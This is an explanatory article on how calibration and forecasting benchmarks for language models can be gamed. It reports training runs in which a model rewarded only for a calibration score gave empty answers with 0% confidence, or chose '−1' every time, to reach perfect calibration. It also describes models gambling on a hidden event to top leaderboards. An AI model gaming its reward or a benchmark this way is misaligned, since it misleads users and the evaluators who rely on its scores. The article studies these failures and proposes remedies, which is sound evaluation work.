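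Damani and colleagues prove that, to remove the problem completely, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score that difference never exceeds 1, but for the log score it has no limit, so no finite bonus is enough, although a larger one makes the problem much smaller. With a bonus of 10 points, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence beats only answers with less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. An organiser who accepts only confidences between 0.1% and 99.9%, the range Metaculus uses, would need a bonus of about 6.9 points, but the ranking would then depend mostly on accuracy.

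### What happens in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table compares several rewards and gives calibration error as a fraction.

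| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
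| Brier score only | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model's Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.235 it would have got by always stating 62% confidence, which could also have produced a low calibration error. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, after training on correctness alone. So the model learned something about which of its answers were more likely to be right, though the gain over a constant confidence is modest. In a separate run on maths problems, the combined reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

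The last row shows the exploit in practice. When the researchers took the model already trained for correctness and trained it further on the Brier score alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% when they applied the same reward only to the part of the response that assessed confidence.

The log score failed in a simpler task, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also let it answer "−1" with 0% confidence if it was really unsure. With the log score in the reward, the model chose −1 almost every time, which gave it 0% accuracy and perfect calibration. With the Brier score, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score never did this, perhaps because no prompt there offered an answer known to be wrong.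 Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model.

Another solution is to have one model answer and a second model state the confidence. Terven and colleagues trained such a checker in 2026. They generated four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and used the log score to train the checker to predict which were right. Because the checker can't change the answer, it can't improve its score by making the answer wrong. The disadvantage is that the developer has to run a second model.

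### Choosing which score to publish

Even when each score is sound, a developer can advertise whichever one favors its model. On *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, so both companies could truthfully claim first place.

Calibration error is especially easy to game because it can favour the less useful forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and has zero calibration error. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster's calibration error is about one percentage point, although the forecast is more informative and has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

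Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. An organiser can go further by naming the main score before testing begins and publishing every answer with its confidence and mark, so that anyone can calculate other scores. Readers cannot compare models on calibration when a leaderboard omits the figure for some of them. In November 2026, two of the 55 entries on Scale's leaderboard had no calibration error listed, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 in fourth place. Scale runs the tests itself, so this is not evidence that a developer hid a bad result.

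### Fitting confidence to a known mix of questions

A developer who knows what a benchmark contains can train a model to state the right confidence for that benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. A model can learn to state lower confidence on questions in that style without getting better at judging its own reasoning. No proper score will penalise this, because the lower confidence is more accurate on those questions. The problem appears when users ask about something else. In the HotpotQA experiment, calibration error was 0.03 on the training task and 0.21 on the other datasets.

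Forecasting benchmarks can contain many predictable questions. When Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. In one template, the question was whether a country would have more than ten times its recent number of violent events, and the answer is presumably almost always no. Learning such frequencies is part of forecasting, but it doesn't show much about a model's judgement on unfamiliar questions.

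Questions written from news reports have a similar weakness, because news covers things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask in advance unless it was going to happen. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from that dataset and gave it no news. It chose the right answer to later four-option questions up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. An organiser can run this test before releasing a benchmark and remove the kinds of question that the small model answers easily. Changing the mix of question types between rounds and reporting calibration separately for each type also helps.

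The mix of questions also affects the Brier score. Suppose half the questions are as uncertain as a coin toss and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but learns nothing about the coin-toss questions averages 0.125. A forecaster who gives every rare event a 5% chance but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin-toss questions averages 0.099 and wins. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would show both skills.

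### Questions whose answers have leaked

A model that has memorised an answer can state 100% confidence and be right, and the joint reward gives it the full point. A model that normally averages 0.36 points per question would average 0.42 if a tenth of the questions had leaked, and its calibration would look excellent.

Scale keeps a private set of questions to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones, but it does not currently publish results on that set. In September 2026, some of the private questions replaced easy ones in HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the exam. If enough questions stay private, publishing each model's public and private scores would let readers see gaps that suggest overfitting.

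Leaks are harder to avoid when researchers test a model on past events as if they were still in the future. Paleka and colleagues describe three ways in which the outcome can get through:

- The selection of questions can reveal it. In 2021 someone could ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a researcher uses that question in 2025 because its answer is known, the answer must be no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, by Halawi and colleagues, and 10% in another, by Tao and colleagues, gave away their answers in a similar way.
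- A search restricted by date can return later information. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.
- A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff, which developers publish as guidance for users and not as a guarantee.

Evaluators can reduce leaks of later information by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date, searching an archive with reliable dates, and choosing events after the model's release. The safest method is to collect forecasts before the events happen, though this can take months. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tests for leaks directly by giving a model only a date and asking about an economic outcome that it could know only from later text. A single year contains too few varied outcomes for this test to show whether the model remembers particular quarters.

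### When the grader is wrong

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating the probability that its answer will be marked right, which can differ from the probability that the answer is right if the grader makes mistakes. If the grader reverses 5% of its marks at random, an answer that is certainly right has a 95% chance of being marked right, so the best confidence to state is 95%. Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect of such errors under the log score when the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who reports the true probabilities except where they fall outside a minimum and maximum she has chosen, a 5% error rate makes the best limits about 9% and 91%.

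Automatic graders can be fairly accurate on short factual questions. Moon compared automatic marks with carefully checked labels on 240 random replies to such questions. His main grader, a language model, agreed with the labels on 97.1% of replies, a second language model on 95.4%, and a text-matching program on 83.8%. Graders may make more errors on difficult questions. Humanity's Last Exam uses o3-mini, a model from January 2025, to judge much newer models, although o3-mini only has to compare their answers with a key.

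Errors in the answer key may be a bigger problem. According to Wikipedia, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. If that estimate is right, a perfect model that stated 100% confidence on those questions would have a calibration error of about 30 points, and would look worse calibrated than a model trained to match the key.

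An organiser can have people check a random sample of marks, publish the error rate, and treat score differences smaller than that rate with caution. The organiser also needs to update the scores when errors are corrected. HLE-Rolling incorporates a year of checks and outside feedback, but Scale's main table still uses the 2,500 questions fixed in April 2025.

### Betting on one hidden event

A single event can decide many questions. In September 2024, forecasts about American politics in 2025 depended heavily on who would win the presidential election. A model that reported its actual confidence would weigh both possibilities on every question. A model that assumed one winner would score very well or very badly across the whole benchmark, which would give it a better chance of coming first.

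Paleka and colleagues show this with coins. A hidden toss of a fair coin decides whether each coin in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. The table gives the average log score per toss (higher is better) for three forecasters who never change their forecast.

| Stated chance of heads | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
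| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 50% (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but almost never wins, because one of the gamblers almost always beats her. More tosses make her loss more likely, since they all depend on the same hidden event.

Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble like this, because their forecasts are not very consistent with one another. But the same effect can occur without any intent. If many models lean towards different outcomes, the one that happened to lean the right way will top the leaderboard, and its score will overstate its skill, much as the best score from many private trials does.

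The proposed remedy is to test over several separate periods, moving both the forecast dates and the outcome dates, so that the same election is unknown in only one period. In the coin example, a gambler tested over four such periods would have to guess all four hidden events correctly to beat the honest forecaster on total score, which happens one time in 16. With dozens of models on a leaderboard, one may still manage it. An organiser can therefore publish each model's score for every period, so that readers can check whether the leader did well throughout or won by a large margin in one.
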